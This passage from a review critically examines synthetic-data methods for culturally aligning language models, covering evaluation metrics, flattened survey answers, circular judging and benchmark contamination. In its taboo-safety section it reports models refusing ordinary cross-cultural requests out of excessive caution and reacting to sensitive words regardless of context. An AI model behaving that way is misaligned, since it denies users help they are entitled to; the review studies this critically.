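which compares how common the answer is in culture c with how likely the model is to give it by default. The first term is unknown, so Yao and colleagues replace it with p_θ(y | x, c), the model's own estimate of what people in that culture would answer. Bayes' rule then gives the representativeness score. The real culture no longer appears in the formula.

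Suppose we ask whether grown children should live with their parents. The model gives "yes" a probability of 40% by default and 80% when the prompt names a certain country, but only 30% of people there would say yes. The score for "yes" is log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1, and the score for "no" is log₂(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.6. If we used the true 30% instead of the model's 80%, "yes" would score about −0.4 and "no" about 0.2. The method therefore selects the wrong answer, and training on it strengthens the error.

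Yao and colleagues prove that a higher-scoring answer produces a larger training update. But the proof assumes that the candidate answers are about equally common in the real culture, so it can't show that the method would reject a false answer.

One proposed remedy for bias is to average over many raters. It draws on a theory from anthropology that agreement among knowledgeable people shows what their culture holds to be correct. Agreement is good evidence if people make their mistakes independently. If 21 independent raters are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 83% of the time. But when one model plays all 21 raters, they share whatever errors come from its pretraining, and voting can't remove those errors.

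To validate the raters, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 play seven roles for each of seven countries: three ordinary people, three cultural experts and a researcher from another culture. Each role answered questions from Pew Research Center surveys. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among real respondents.

| Country | Agreement between roles | Single role correct | Consensus correct |
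|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86% | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| Germany | 85% | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| Japan | 81% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| Russia | 80% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| Poland | 81% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| Mexico | 79% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Nigeria | 80% | 58.8% | 59.9% |

The consensus was better in every country, by 1.75 points on average, so the vote corrects some errors. But the roles agreed much more often than they were right. If two of the roles for Japan are each correct on about 56% of questions and give the same answer on 81%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 25%. The same calculation gives at least about 20% for each of the other countries. More votes from the same model would correct few of these errors. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, which simulated the raters in many of the other experiments.

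The reward for difference is also risky because the generator writes all the reference answers. If it exaggerates the contrast between Korea and Japan, an exaggerated Korean answer will look more distinctive and score higher. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the models they tested exaggerated differences between groups. True statements about widely shared values would also earn little for distinctiveness, such as a statement about making one's parents proud, which matters to most Jordanians and most Americans.

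Yao and colleagues checked this part of the method by having native speakers from the United States, China, Japan and Poland rate 800 of the synthetic examples. The program's classifications agreed with theirs in 91% to 95% of cases. Native raters also judged the data more accurate and more culturally important than the other datasets in the comparison. Most of the text evidently makes sense to people who know the culture.

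However, the rating scale favours explicit cultural content. A culturally neutral answer that would suit people anywhere gets 2 out of 5. To get 4, an answer must explicitly show core features of the culture. A Korean reader might find plain advice about a difficult boss sensible, but it would get a low score. The published CAReDiO answer to that question recommends building *jeong*, an emotional bond, at "ddeokbokki nights", named after a dish of spicy rice cakes. A British user who wants to become more honest learns about British humour and "keeping it British". These answers are distinctive, but they also resemble the caricatures that Cheng and colleagues described, in which references to the group displace the topic.

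### Comparison with human-made data

Yao and colleagues tested CAReDiO on 15 cultures and compared it with CultureData, a collection they assembled from public datasets. They describe CultureData as manually curated, but elsewhere in the paper they describe one of its sources as text filtered automatically from Wikipedia, so the collection may not be entirely human-made. They used up to 1,000 examples per culture from each dataset. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. CulturalBench tests cultural knowledge with questions that people wrote. Prism uses questions from real conversations, and a judge model rates the answers from 1 to 5.

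| | Untrained | Role-play prompt | CultureData | CAReDiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, easy | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| CulturalBench, hard | 38.9 | 36.7 | 40.1 | 40.2 |
| Prism (out of 5) | 2.10 | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.87 |
| Pew survey questions | 53.3 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| World Values Survey | 59.7 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Average (Prism out of 100) | 53.2 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 62.5 |

CAReDiO's average is two points higher than CultureData's, but almost all of that gap comes from one test, Prism. On the other four tests, the two differ by 0.03 points on average. With the larger model Gemma-3-27B, CAReDiO also led by 4.6 points on the harder knowledge test, although Prism still accounted for most of the gap in averages.

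The format of the data may explain much of the Prism result. CAReDiO's examples are about 12 times as long as CultureData's, which include database entries that a language model turned into short sentences. Training on full answers better prepares a model for a test that asks for them. Native raters in four countries preferred CAReDiO's responses to those of the baselines. However, the agreement figures for this experiment cover only role-play, CulturePark and CAReDiO, so the raters may never have compared CAReDiO directly with CultureData.

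CAReDiO's advantage over a role-play prompt was smaller for stronger models. The gain was 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.4 for Gemma-3-27B and 1.0 for GPT-4.1. A model that already responds well to a prompt seems to have less to gain from elicitation.

Yao and colleagues also ran a test on six cultures in which Qwen2.5-7B both generated the data and was trained on it. The trained model scored 76.9 on the easy knowledge questions and 42.0 on the hard ones, compared with 76.8 and 41.2 for the untrained model with a role-play prompt. Without that prompt, the untrained model scored 42.4 on the hard questions, slightly better than the trained one. The Prism rating rose from 3.47 to 4.00. Training barely improved the model's answers to questions of fact, but the judge considered its writing much more culturally aware. Yao and colleagues report efficient alignment with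 as few as 200 examples, and on Prism the model reached top performance with only 100. They found that stronger generators improved the results further, as one would expect from distillation, and they acknowledge that the method may struggle with cultures that current models know little about.

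## Does the training make a model behave differently for different cultures?

CultureLLM, CulturePark and CAReDiO mostly compared trained and untrained models on tests for the same culture. To find out whether the gains depend on the culture, researchers also need to run those tests on models trained on other cultures' answers.

*From Surveys to Narratives* applies this check to CultureLLM's training data. The researchers trained ten versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are newer open models than those CultureLLM used. Each model had one version for each of CultureLLM's nine cultures and one for Greek, and every version took the tests for all ten cultures. As in CultureLLM's main evaluation, most of the tests ask whether a text is offensive, hateful or threatening.

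### A score for distinctiveness

The paper condenses these results into a cultural distinctiveness score called C-DIST. Let M_ij be the F1 score of the version trained for culture i on the tests for culture j. For each culture, we divide the score of its own version by the best score that any version achieved on the same tests, and then average over the n cultures:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ_i M_ii / max_j M_ji.

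Suppose there are only two versions, with these invented scores:

| | Arabic tests | Korean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic version | 40 | 45 |
| Korean version | 50 | 60 |

On the Arabic tests, the Arabic version scored 40 and the best version scored 50, a ratio of 0.8. The Korean version was the best on the Korean tests, so its ratio is 1. The distinctiveness score is the average of the two ratios, 0.9.

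A high score doesn't show that the versions differ, though a low score does show that some versions suit their own cultures worse than another version does. A score of 1 is meant to be ideal because every version is then the best on its own culture's tests, but versions that gave identical answers would also score 1, since they would all tie for best. In this example, the Korean version is better on both tests, so nobody would have a reason to use the Arabic one, yet the score is still 0.9.

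### The right culture hardly helped

After training on CultureLLM's data, Llama-3.1-8B-IT scored 0.76, Gemma-2-9B-IT scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B-IT scored 0.92. "IT" stands for instruction-tuned, meaning the developer had already trained the model to follow requests.

The Spanish version of Llama did best on the tests for eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali and German. Only the Chinese and Spanish versions had the top score on the tests for their own cultures. On the Arabic tests, the Arabic version's score was 42% of the Spanish version's.

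Calculated from the paper's full results, the same ratios average 0.72 for versions tested on cultures other than their own, compared with 0.76 for the matching versions. Training on a culture's own survey answers therefore had little advantage over training on another culture's. Using the Spanish version for every culture would have given 0.98. Survey answers from Argentina and Mexico are unlikely to show what offends people in Bangladesh, so the Spanish version probably just turned out better at the tests. The researchers used a single random seed, and a different version might have done best in another training run.

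Qwen scored much higher, at 0.92, but its average F1 hardly changed with training. The score may be high because its ten versions performed similarly on each test, rather than because each had specialised.

### Answering in the right format

The survey data also did little to improve average performance. The table compares the untrained models with the culture-specific versions, each tested on its own culture. An answer is invalid if it doesn't contain a usable label.

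| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Invalid before | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20.12% | 14.68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21.20% | 10.82% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 40.43 | 39.22 | 11.75% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-IT | 49.13 | 48.49 | 6.8% | 0% |

Only the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, improved. The researchers attribute this to better instruction following rather than a better grasp of cultural values, because invalid answers became rarer. In one invalid answer, a model that was supposed to judge whether a tweet was offensive continued the tweet instead.

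The results for the instruction-tuned models strengthen the case. Llama-3.1-8B-IT gave half as many invalid answers after training, yet its F1 fell by two points, so its valid answers probably became less accurate. That drop is too small to rely on, since the paper also gives a score of 29.61 for what appears to be the same trained model. But there is no sign of the large gains that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5.

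All the Llama scores are also very low. Random guessing on a balanced test with two labels would give an F1 of about 50. Scores between 20 and 40 suggest that the model was struggling with the task itself, so these tests are a poor way to detect cultural differences in its judgment.

The researchers also trained a single version of Llama-3.1-8B-IT on the data for all ten cultures. It reached an average F1 of 34.57 and beat the culture-specific versions in nine of the ten cultures. This may be because it had about ten times as much data. But the cultures often give different answers to the same questions, and the paper's format for survey examples doesn't name the culture, so the model did better without being able to learn which answer belongs to which culture. However, *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that combining cultures sometimes made results worse, and that data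 written for a specific task worked better than CultureLLM's broad questions about values.

A different kind of test supports the explanation based on format. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 3,200 handwritten statements about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each with three possible endings. Gemma-2-9B chose the right ending 34.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers then trained it on 12 examples from one country at a time, using a method that trains a model to produce outputs more like the demonstrations than its own earlier attempts. Its accuracy rose by 22.8 points on average across the 13 choices of country. SILMA, a model built for Arabic that started at 70.8%, gained only 1.1 points.

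Twelve examples can't contain enough facts about Arab life to explain such a large gain. Almheiri and colleagues see the results as evidence that cultural knowledge transfers between countries, but they also found that examples from Indonesia or the United States could match or beat Arab ones on the multiple-choice questions. So the training must have worked at least partly by helping the model use what it already knew, or by teaching it how to choose an option.

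### Factual knowledge and added descriptions

Cultural training can also affect answers unrelated to culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* includes results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology. Training on survey data lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-IT from 45.38 to 42.78 and that of the base model from 35.05 to 33.57.

The scores behind the averages vary widely. The Bengali version of the base model scored 48.67 and the Turkish version 19.74. Because the scores vary this much, as CultureLLM's did on reasoning tasks, a difference of a few points on a cultural test could be a side effect of training.

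The researchers suspected that survey answers alone give a model too little context, so they tried adding two kinds of text: a Wikipedia article on each culture, and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that apply them. NormAd's entry for Egypt, for example, describes showing the sole of one's shoe as impolite, and a British story is about a woman who checks that a friend has time before she visits.

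| Model and training data | Distinctiveness | F1, cultural tests | F1, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-IT, survey only | 0.76 | 29.61 | 42.78 |
| with Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.19 | 49.02 |
| with NormAd | 0.89 | 40.94 | 50.43 |
| with both | 0.76 | 38.21 | 52.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, survey only | 0.81 | 39.22 | 45.31 |
| with Wikipedia | 0.80 | 37.25 | 47.05 |
| with NormAd | 0.83 | 40.01 | 55.19 |
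| with both | 0.73 | 37.90 | 64.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-IT, survey only | 0.92 | 48.05 | 68.32 |
| with Wikipedia | 0.90 | 46.00 | 68.22 |
| with NormAd | 0.94 | 47.67 | 67.51 |
| with both | 0.86 | 44.13 | 67.33 |

The paper's conclusion that these descriptions consistently improve distinctiveness holds only for NormAd. Wikipedia lowered the score for two of the three models, and adding both sources never raised it. The researchers think NormAd's concrete situations give a model more guidance on how to act than an encyclopedia does.

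Even the best improvement is smaller than it looks. NormAd raised Llama's distinctiveness score from 0.76 to 0.89, but the average for versions tested on other cultures also rose, from 0.72 to about 0.81. The advantage of testing a version on its own culture thus grew from 0.04 to 0.08, and the rest of the increase came from the versions performing more evenly. With NormAd, only the Spanish version was the best on its own culture's tests.

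Format mattered here too. After training on NormAd without the survey, Llama-3.1-8B-IT gave invalid answers to 72% of the MMLU questions, and its score fell to 19.63. Adding the survey questions to the training data eliminated the invalid answers. The score had evidently fallen because the model stopped answering with a letter, not because it had lost the knowledge that MMLU tests.

### More alignment, less diversity

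Offensive comments are at best an indirect test of values. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, asked models the survey questions directly. They trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, using 20 respondents per country and 31 questions in three wordings. They then had each model play 80 respondents per country, each described in the prompt by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

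Their measure of alignment is the average similarity S between the model's answer and the real person's:

alignment = average of S(M(q | p, c), H(q | p, c)),

where M is the model's answer to question q as persona p from country c, and H is the human answer. Diversity uses the same similarity to compare the model's answers for personas from two different countries:

diversity = average of 1 − S(M(q | p₁, c₁), M(q | p₂, c₂)), with c₁ ≠ c₂.

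For an ordered scale with k options, the similarity of answers y₁ and y₂ is

S = 1 − |y₁ − y₂| / (k − 1).

On a four-point scale, for example, "agree strongly" and "agree" have a similarity of 2/3. For unordered options, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. The published scores are the two averages multiplied by 100.

Training raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply, as the table shows. The table's last two columns show how often a model gave people's most common answer.

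| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Commonest answer before | Commonest answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2% | 54.8% |
| People | 37.9 | | 50.0% | |

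One survey question, about how often people attend religious services, has seven options. People's answers were spread widely, and only 39% chose the most popular option, the last on the list. The trained models mostly chose that option too. An exception was a version of Qwen3-4B trained without the American and Australian data, which favoured the first option, chosen by only 6% of people.

The models didn't always choose the majority's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' example, 53.8% of people said they somewhat trusted people of another nationality, but nearly every trained model answered "do not trust very much" for every persona. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as defaulting to a cautious middle option close to most people's answers.

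### Why the two measures pull apart

Part of this trade-off follows from how the study defines its measures. Suppose that in each of two countries 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% no, and that nothing in a persona reveals which answer the person gave. Two people from different countries then disagree with a probability of

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Human diversity is therefore 48, although the two countries don't differ at all. A model that answers yes for everyone has an alignment of 60 and a diversity of 0. A model that answers at random in the right proportions has a diversity of 48, but its alignment is only

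0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52,

or 52. Alignment, measured this way, rewards a model for giving everyone the majority's answer. The human figure of 37.9 also includes ordinary disagreement between individuals, so it's too high as a target for differences between cultures.

This can't fully explain why the trained models' answers are so similar across countries. A model that gave each country's most common answer would still answer differently for countries where attendance at religious services is common and countries where it is rare. With a diversity of 5, the answers for two personas from different countries are 95% similar on average.

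Zhang and colleagues also had the models always give their single most likely answer, so a model could have learned that a third of Americans disagree with something and never show it. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested whether such hidden variety exists. Ziaei trained models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries and tested them on six questions that weren't in the training data. Ziaei measured variety as the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means an equal spread.

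The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model based on Llama 3.1. Survey training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% and reduced its spread from 0.64 to 0.50. Ziaei then had it sample from all its likely answers instead of always choosing the top one. Only 3.7% of the answers changed, and the spread rose to just 0.51, so few of the missing opinions were among the model's other likely answers.

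In Ziaei's results, always giving the most common answer to each question, whatever the country, would have been right 52.6% of the time. The untrained version did worse than that, and the trained one beat it by about five points.

The loss was uneven across countries. The trained model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread for Western, rich and industrialised countries but only 11% for Nigeria. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched worst, and found that Qwen2.5-7B's alignment with them fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training, although three of the other models improved. When the researchers left the American and Australian answers out of the training data, alignment with this group fell for all six models, so removing Western data evidently doesn't guarantee better results for everyone else.

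### Flattening without a generator

The training data in both studies was answers that real people gave to interviewers, not answers made up by a language model. Flattening therefore doesn't by itself show that a trained model has copied a generator's stereotypes. It can also happen when a model learns from accurate but varied answers and a short profile contains too little information to predict which answer a person would give.

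Much of the flattening may also happen before any cultural training. Ziaei followed one family of models from pretraining onwards. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B gave answers that varied more than people's, with a spread of 1.22. After general instruction tuning, the spread fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one point. A developer who generates data with an instruction-tuned model therefore starts with a source that has already lost much of its variety. CultureLLM and CulturePark then reduce the survey to one answer per culture, so their training does not push the model to restore that variety.

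Zhang and colleagues suggest that a deeper cause is that training squeezes cultural information into a small part of the network. They compared the most active artificial neurons before and after training and found that, in most cases, less than 10% of those most active before were still among the most active afterwards. They describe this explanation as an interpretation, not a proven cause.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with a different training target. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, they trained models to predict the share of people in a country who chose each answer to a survey question. If 15% of respondents said they were very interested in politics, the model learned to give that answer a probability of 15%, so it was not rewarded for giving everyone the majority's answer.

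As a control, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the test question with a random one. They scored the similarity between predicted and real shares, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives averages for four of their seven models on questions, countries or both that the training had not covered.

| Model | Untrained, wrong country | Untrained, right country | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
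|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.599 | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Vicuna1.5-13B | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 |
| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

Training improved Llama3-8B-Instruct's predictions by 0.210 when the question named the right country and by 0.187, nearly nine-tenths as much, when it named the wrong one. Most of the improvement must therefore come from learning how survey answers are usually distributed in any country. But naming the right country instead of the wrong one improved predictions by 0.014 before training and 0.037 afterwards, and this advantage grew for all seven models. Training made the models respond more to the country, although Cao and colleagues found that their predictions still differed less between countries than people's answers do.

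### Knowing a taboo and acting on it

Survey questions ask for opinions directly, but a user who wants help with a gift or a trip may never mention the relevant custom. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested whether models apply their cultural knowledge in such cases. They collected 2,021 taboos for 77 countries and territories, mostly from travel and culture websites. GPT-4o extracted the statements, and three experts checked them.

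In China, for instance, giving a man a green hat suggests that his wife is unfaithful. The test includes two prompts about this. One asks whether a green hat is an acceptable gift for a Chinese man. The other asks for help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend, which a model should recognise as a trap.

In 68% of the English cases, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo when asked directly but broke it when given the trap. Qwen3-8B did the same in 63%. Each model both recognised and respected the taboo in fewer than 30% of cases. A model can therefore look much more adapted to a culture on a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge than it is in its ordinary replies.

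A third type of question changes the country, for example by asking whether one may give a green hat to a Saudi Arabian. A model that has learned to avoid green hats altogether would fail, so these questions directly test whether a model treats cultures differently. Untrained models were too cautious on 9% to 48% of them, depending on the model and language.

He and colleagues then trained models on new trap questions, leaving out any that closely resembled the test questions. GPT-4o wrote the answers, each with a refusal, an explanation of the taboo and a suggested alternative. Training Qwen3-8B on these alone reduced its violation rate from 67.5% to 22.0%. But its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 75.6% to 69.0%, because it had begun to react to sensitive words regardless of context.

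The final training set therefore combined 658 trap questions with 2,432 question-and-answer pairs based on the World Values Survey and 24 direct questions about taboos. With this mixture, violations fell almost as far, to 23.3%, and accuracy rose to 78.1%. The share of taboos that Qwen3-8B knew but broke dropped from 63% to 22%.

This is good evidence that synthetic data can change a model's behaviour and not just its answers on tests. The taboos came from external text, while GPT-4o mainly supplied examples of how to apply them. GPT-4o also wrote the trap questions in the test and judged the replies, but its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators.

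The role of the survey data is less clear. He and colleagues believe that training on people's beliefs and values made the model less oversensitive. But the survey pairs don't mention green hats, and they also gave the model thousands of questions to answer without refusing. Ordinary questions on any subject might have had the same effect, and the study has no comparison that would rule this out.

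### A favourable comparison

CultureLLM and CulturePark perform well in another recent evaluation. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared them with three general alignment methods (MARL-Focal, TrinityX and H³Fusion) and two open models without cultural training. Its dataset contains 1,500 English prompts about subjects such as festivals, crafts, food and language, and more than half are about festivals.

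The combined score adds the percentages for helpfulness and honesty, subtracts the percentage of harmful answers and divides by three, so a perfect model would score 66.7. The paper also counts answers with at least one of four cultural faults: stereotyping, treating a varied culture as uniform, excessive caution, and applying a norm in the wrong context.

| Model | Combined score | At least one fault | Treats a culture as uniform |
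|---|---|---|---|
| CulturePark | 49.1 | 36.4% | 15.8% |
| CultureLLM | 48.1 | 41.2% | 18.4% |
| H³Fusion | 46.2 | 49.6% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.5 | 52.7% | 22.9% |
| TrinityX | 44.4 | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.5 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| MARL-Focal | 42.8 | 57.9% | 26.4% |

The culturally trained models did best on every measure in the table, and CulturePark's rate of faulty answers was 18.5 points lower than Qwen3-8B's. If synthetic cultural data mainly spread stereotypes, we would expect the culturally trained models to do worse.

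But Kashyap and colleagues don't compare either model with the same model before cultural training, and they don't say which base models they used. CulturePark's lead over Qwen3-8B could therefore come from the cultural data, a different base model, or both. Claude 3 Opus, a general model from 2024, scored 50.3 on the same measure, slightly more than CulturePark.

Automated judges scored helpfulness, harm and honesty. GPT-4.1 had written the reference answers in the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B had selected which ones to keep. The paper doesn't explain who or what identified the four kinds of fault. People took part in one check, which covered how a model had sorted prompts by subject but not the quality of the answers.

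The test also rewards acknowledging that cultures differ, while CultureLLM and CulturePark aim to fit a model's answers to a particular culture. In the paper's main example, someone asks whether every family gathering should include alcohol. The preferred answer is that practices vary and that hosts should consider people's culture, religion and preferences. This is sensible advice, but a model could give the same answer to users in Jordan and Germany.

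## Are the tests independent of the models that wrote the data?

In the comparison that CulturePark won, language models wrote the reference answers and scored the replies. CulturePark's high score shows that its answers resembled what those models would write or score highly, which is evidence about a culture only if the models represent that culture accurately.

A test can depend on the training data in four ways. The simplest is that both draw on the same survey, so a model can answer reworded survey questions from memory. Those answers may be true, but they are poor evidence of how the model handles the rest of the culture.

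A developer can also build the test the same way as the training data. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 questions with one procedure, trains a model on 900 and tests it on the other 100. The model hasn't seen the test questions, but it has practised their format and usual subjects. Any systematic error in the procedure will appear in both sets.

A model related to the generator may have written the test questions. If a generator never mentions divorce when it writes about family life, a test written by the same model will probably leave it out too, so the test won't reveal the gap.

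Finally, the judge may make the same errors as the generator. If both models are wrong in the same way about how Koreans treat their managers, the judge will mark the trained model's mistake as correct.

The table applies these four criteria to the main published tests, each paired with a method that used it.

| Test and method | Same survey | Same construction | Related question writer | Related judge |
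|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation labels (CultureLLM, CulturePark) | No | No | No | No judge |
| World Values Survey items (CultureSPA) | Yes | Yes, training questions imitate the survey's | No | No judge |
| VSM 2013 (CulturePark) | No | Partly, both use fixed-choice opinions | No | No judge |
| 65 open questions (CultureLLM) | Yes, same topics | Partly | Yes, GPT-4 | Different family |
| Prism conversations (CAReDiO) | No | No | No | Possibly |
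| CulturalBench (CAReDiO) | No | No | No | No judge |

A test can be independent of the generator and still not measure cultural knowledge. The moderation labels don't depend on the generator, but 56 of the 59 tests that Li and colleagues used for CultureLLM have only two possible labels, such as offensive or not offensive. CulturalBench comes closer to an independent test of cultural knowledge, and CAReDiO raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on it by only 1.3 to 1.5 points.

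### Where NORMCRAFT's data comes from

Several kinds of dependence can build up in one evaluation, as in *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses two models. The first reads a user's situation and states the cultural norms that apply. The method does not train the second model, which receives those norms in its prompt and writes the reply. If the user asks about sunscreen, for example, the norms can lead the second model to add advice on suitable clothing.

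The norm-writing model learned from data with a long history:

1. Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, describes etiquette in many countries on the basis of community interviews and expert checks. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, had GPT-4-turbo turn its norms into short rules and 2,633 stories for 75 countries. GPT-4 filtered the results.
2. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, combined NormAd with statements from Wikipedia. GPT-4o condensed each norm into an expectation of at most 22 words and invented a personal preference that conflicts with it. GPT-5.4-mini then flagged unclear or invalid items for removal.
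3. Zhang and colleagues collected 6,536 distinct expectations as seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote situations in which someone has yet to act, follows the norm or breaks it. It also wrote the desired answers and reviewed the results.
4. The final training set has 1,290 examples from 610 seeds, covering 124 countries and regions.

Under one NormAd rule, guests in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate. A rule like this would pass through five OpenAI and Anthropic models before it reached the trained model. The norm still comes from outside text, so the data is much less circular than norms a generator produces without a source.

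People checked samples of the data, but they did not check whether the norms were true. For NormAd, crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India compared 300 stories, drawn from all 75 countries, with the source text, and on average endorsed 84% of what they checked. Borah and colleagues had four annotators judge whether the situations were clear and the invented preferences were plausible.

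### How independent were its tests?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the norms on their own, before any reply. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored each output from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference norm. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's scores without training, with three worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting), and after training.

| Test | Source of the reference norms | Untrained | Few-shot | Trained |
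|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | Same procedure as the training data | 0.660 | 0.763 | 0.828 |
| CultureBank | TikTok and Reddit posts | 0.463 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
| SafeWorld | GPT-4-turbo, with human checks | 0.478 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
| Moral Stories | Stories about general moral norms | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.831 |

Few-shot prompting raised the score by about 0.10 on each of the three cultural tests. Training added another 0.065 on the held-out examples, but only 0.032 on CultureBank and 0.015 on SafeWorld. The trained model did worse than the few-shot version on Moral Stories. Much of the gain from training therefore seems specific to how Claude wrote the examples.

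SafeWorld, the main test of the replies, also depends on language models. Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWorld*, asked GPT-4-turbo for 100 norms and laws for each of 50 countries, then for variants by region and ethnic group. Models with web search checked the list, and human annotators from different countries made the final decision on what to keep. The annotators could remove false norms but could not add any that were missing from GPT-4-turbo's list. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the test questions, and it had earlier rewritten the norms in NormAd. The judge comes from the same company, but from a much later generation of models.

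For each reply i, the judge lists n_i claims about norms and counts the m_i claims that match the reference. Over N replies,

coverage = (1/N) Σ 1[m_i > 0]

faithfulness = (1/N) Σ m_i / max(n_i, 1),

where 1[m_i > 0] is 1 if anything matches and 0 otherwise. A reply with four claims, one of them matching, counts fully towards coverage and a quarter towards faithfulness.

On SafeWorld's 483 cultural questions, NORMCRAFT reached 76.8% coverage, compared with 52.4% when the replying model received no norms. Training explains little of this difference, since coverage was already 72.7% with the untrained norm-writing model and 74.1% with few-shot prompting. When the judge scored the same replies a second time, its overall results changed by up to 1.8 points, so NORMCRAFT's 2.7-point lead over few-shot prompting is uncertain.

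The effect also varied with model size. Zhang and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3.5. Coverage rose by 4.1 points at the size used in their main results, but fell by more than two points at both the next smaller and the next larger size. Faithfulness is better evidence for the method because it rose at all five sizes, by 2.9 to 9.8 points.

On CultureBank, coverage was 81.3% without norms and 81.6% with NORMCRAFT. Replies could be six times as long as on SafeWorld, so almost any reply had room for a match. Faithfulness rose from 17.2% without norms to 28.1% with NORMCRAFT. This test is not fully independent either, because Claude models chose which CultureBank questions to keep, without human validation.

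### The human check

Two annotators then scored replies to 50 SafeWorld situations without knowing which system had written them.

| Source of guidance | Coverage, judge | Coverage, people | Faithfulness, judge | Faithfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 51.0 | 29.2 | 27.5 |
| None, but replying model fine-tuned | 64.0 | 55.0 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Few-shot norm-writing model | 80.0 | 75.0 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
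| NORMCRAFT | 70.0 | 73.0 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

In the human comparison, few-shot prompting beat NORMCRAFT by 75.0% to 73.0%. The judge also ranked few-shot prompting first on these 50 situations, so the reversal comes from the choice of situations, not from disagreement between people and the judge. The 95% interval for the human comparison runs from 14 points in favour of few-shot prompting to 10 points in favour of NORMCRAFT, so the check can't show which is better. It does support the broader claim that supplying norms helps, because NORMCRAFT beat unguided replies by 22 points, with an interval from 9 to 35.

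The annotators decided whether a reply matched the reference norm, which requires careful reading but no knowledge of the country. Their agreement with the judge therefore doesn't show that the references are true or complete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the references may omit valid alternatives, and that their scores measure agreement with those references, not benefit to users or approval by communities. They also warn that quality control can miss cultural assumptions shared within one model family, since Claude both wrote and reviewed the data.

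### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Zhang and colleagues checked that the training data and the held-out examples shared no seeds or identical messages. But they point out that two different seeds can still express related norms. For example, one seed might be about taking off shoes at a friend's door, and another about the slippers a host offers guests.

Most developers check for test questions in their training data by looking for matching strings of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that searches for shared eight-word sequences and notes that it will miss any paraphrased or translated test question. CultureLLM's rewritten survey questions would probably pass such a filter, because GPT-4 was instructed to change their structure.

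Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a test question but different wording, then applied several published filters to these duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces programming problems and 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

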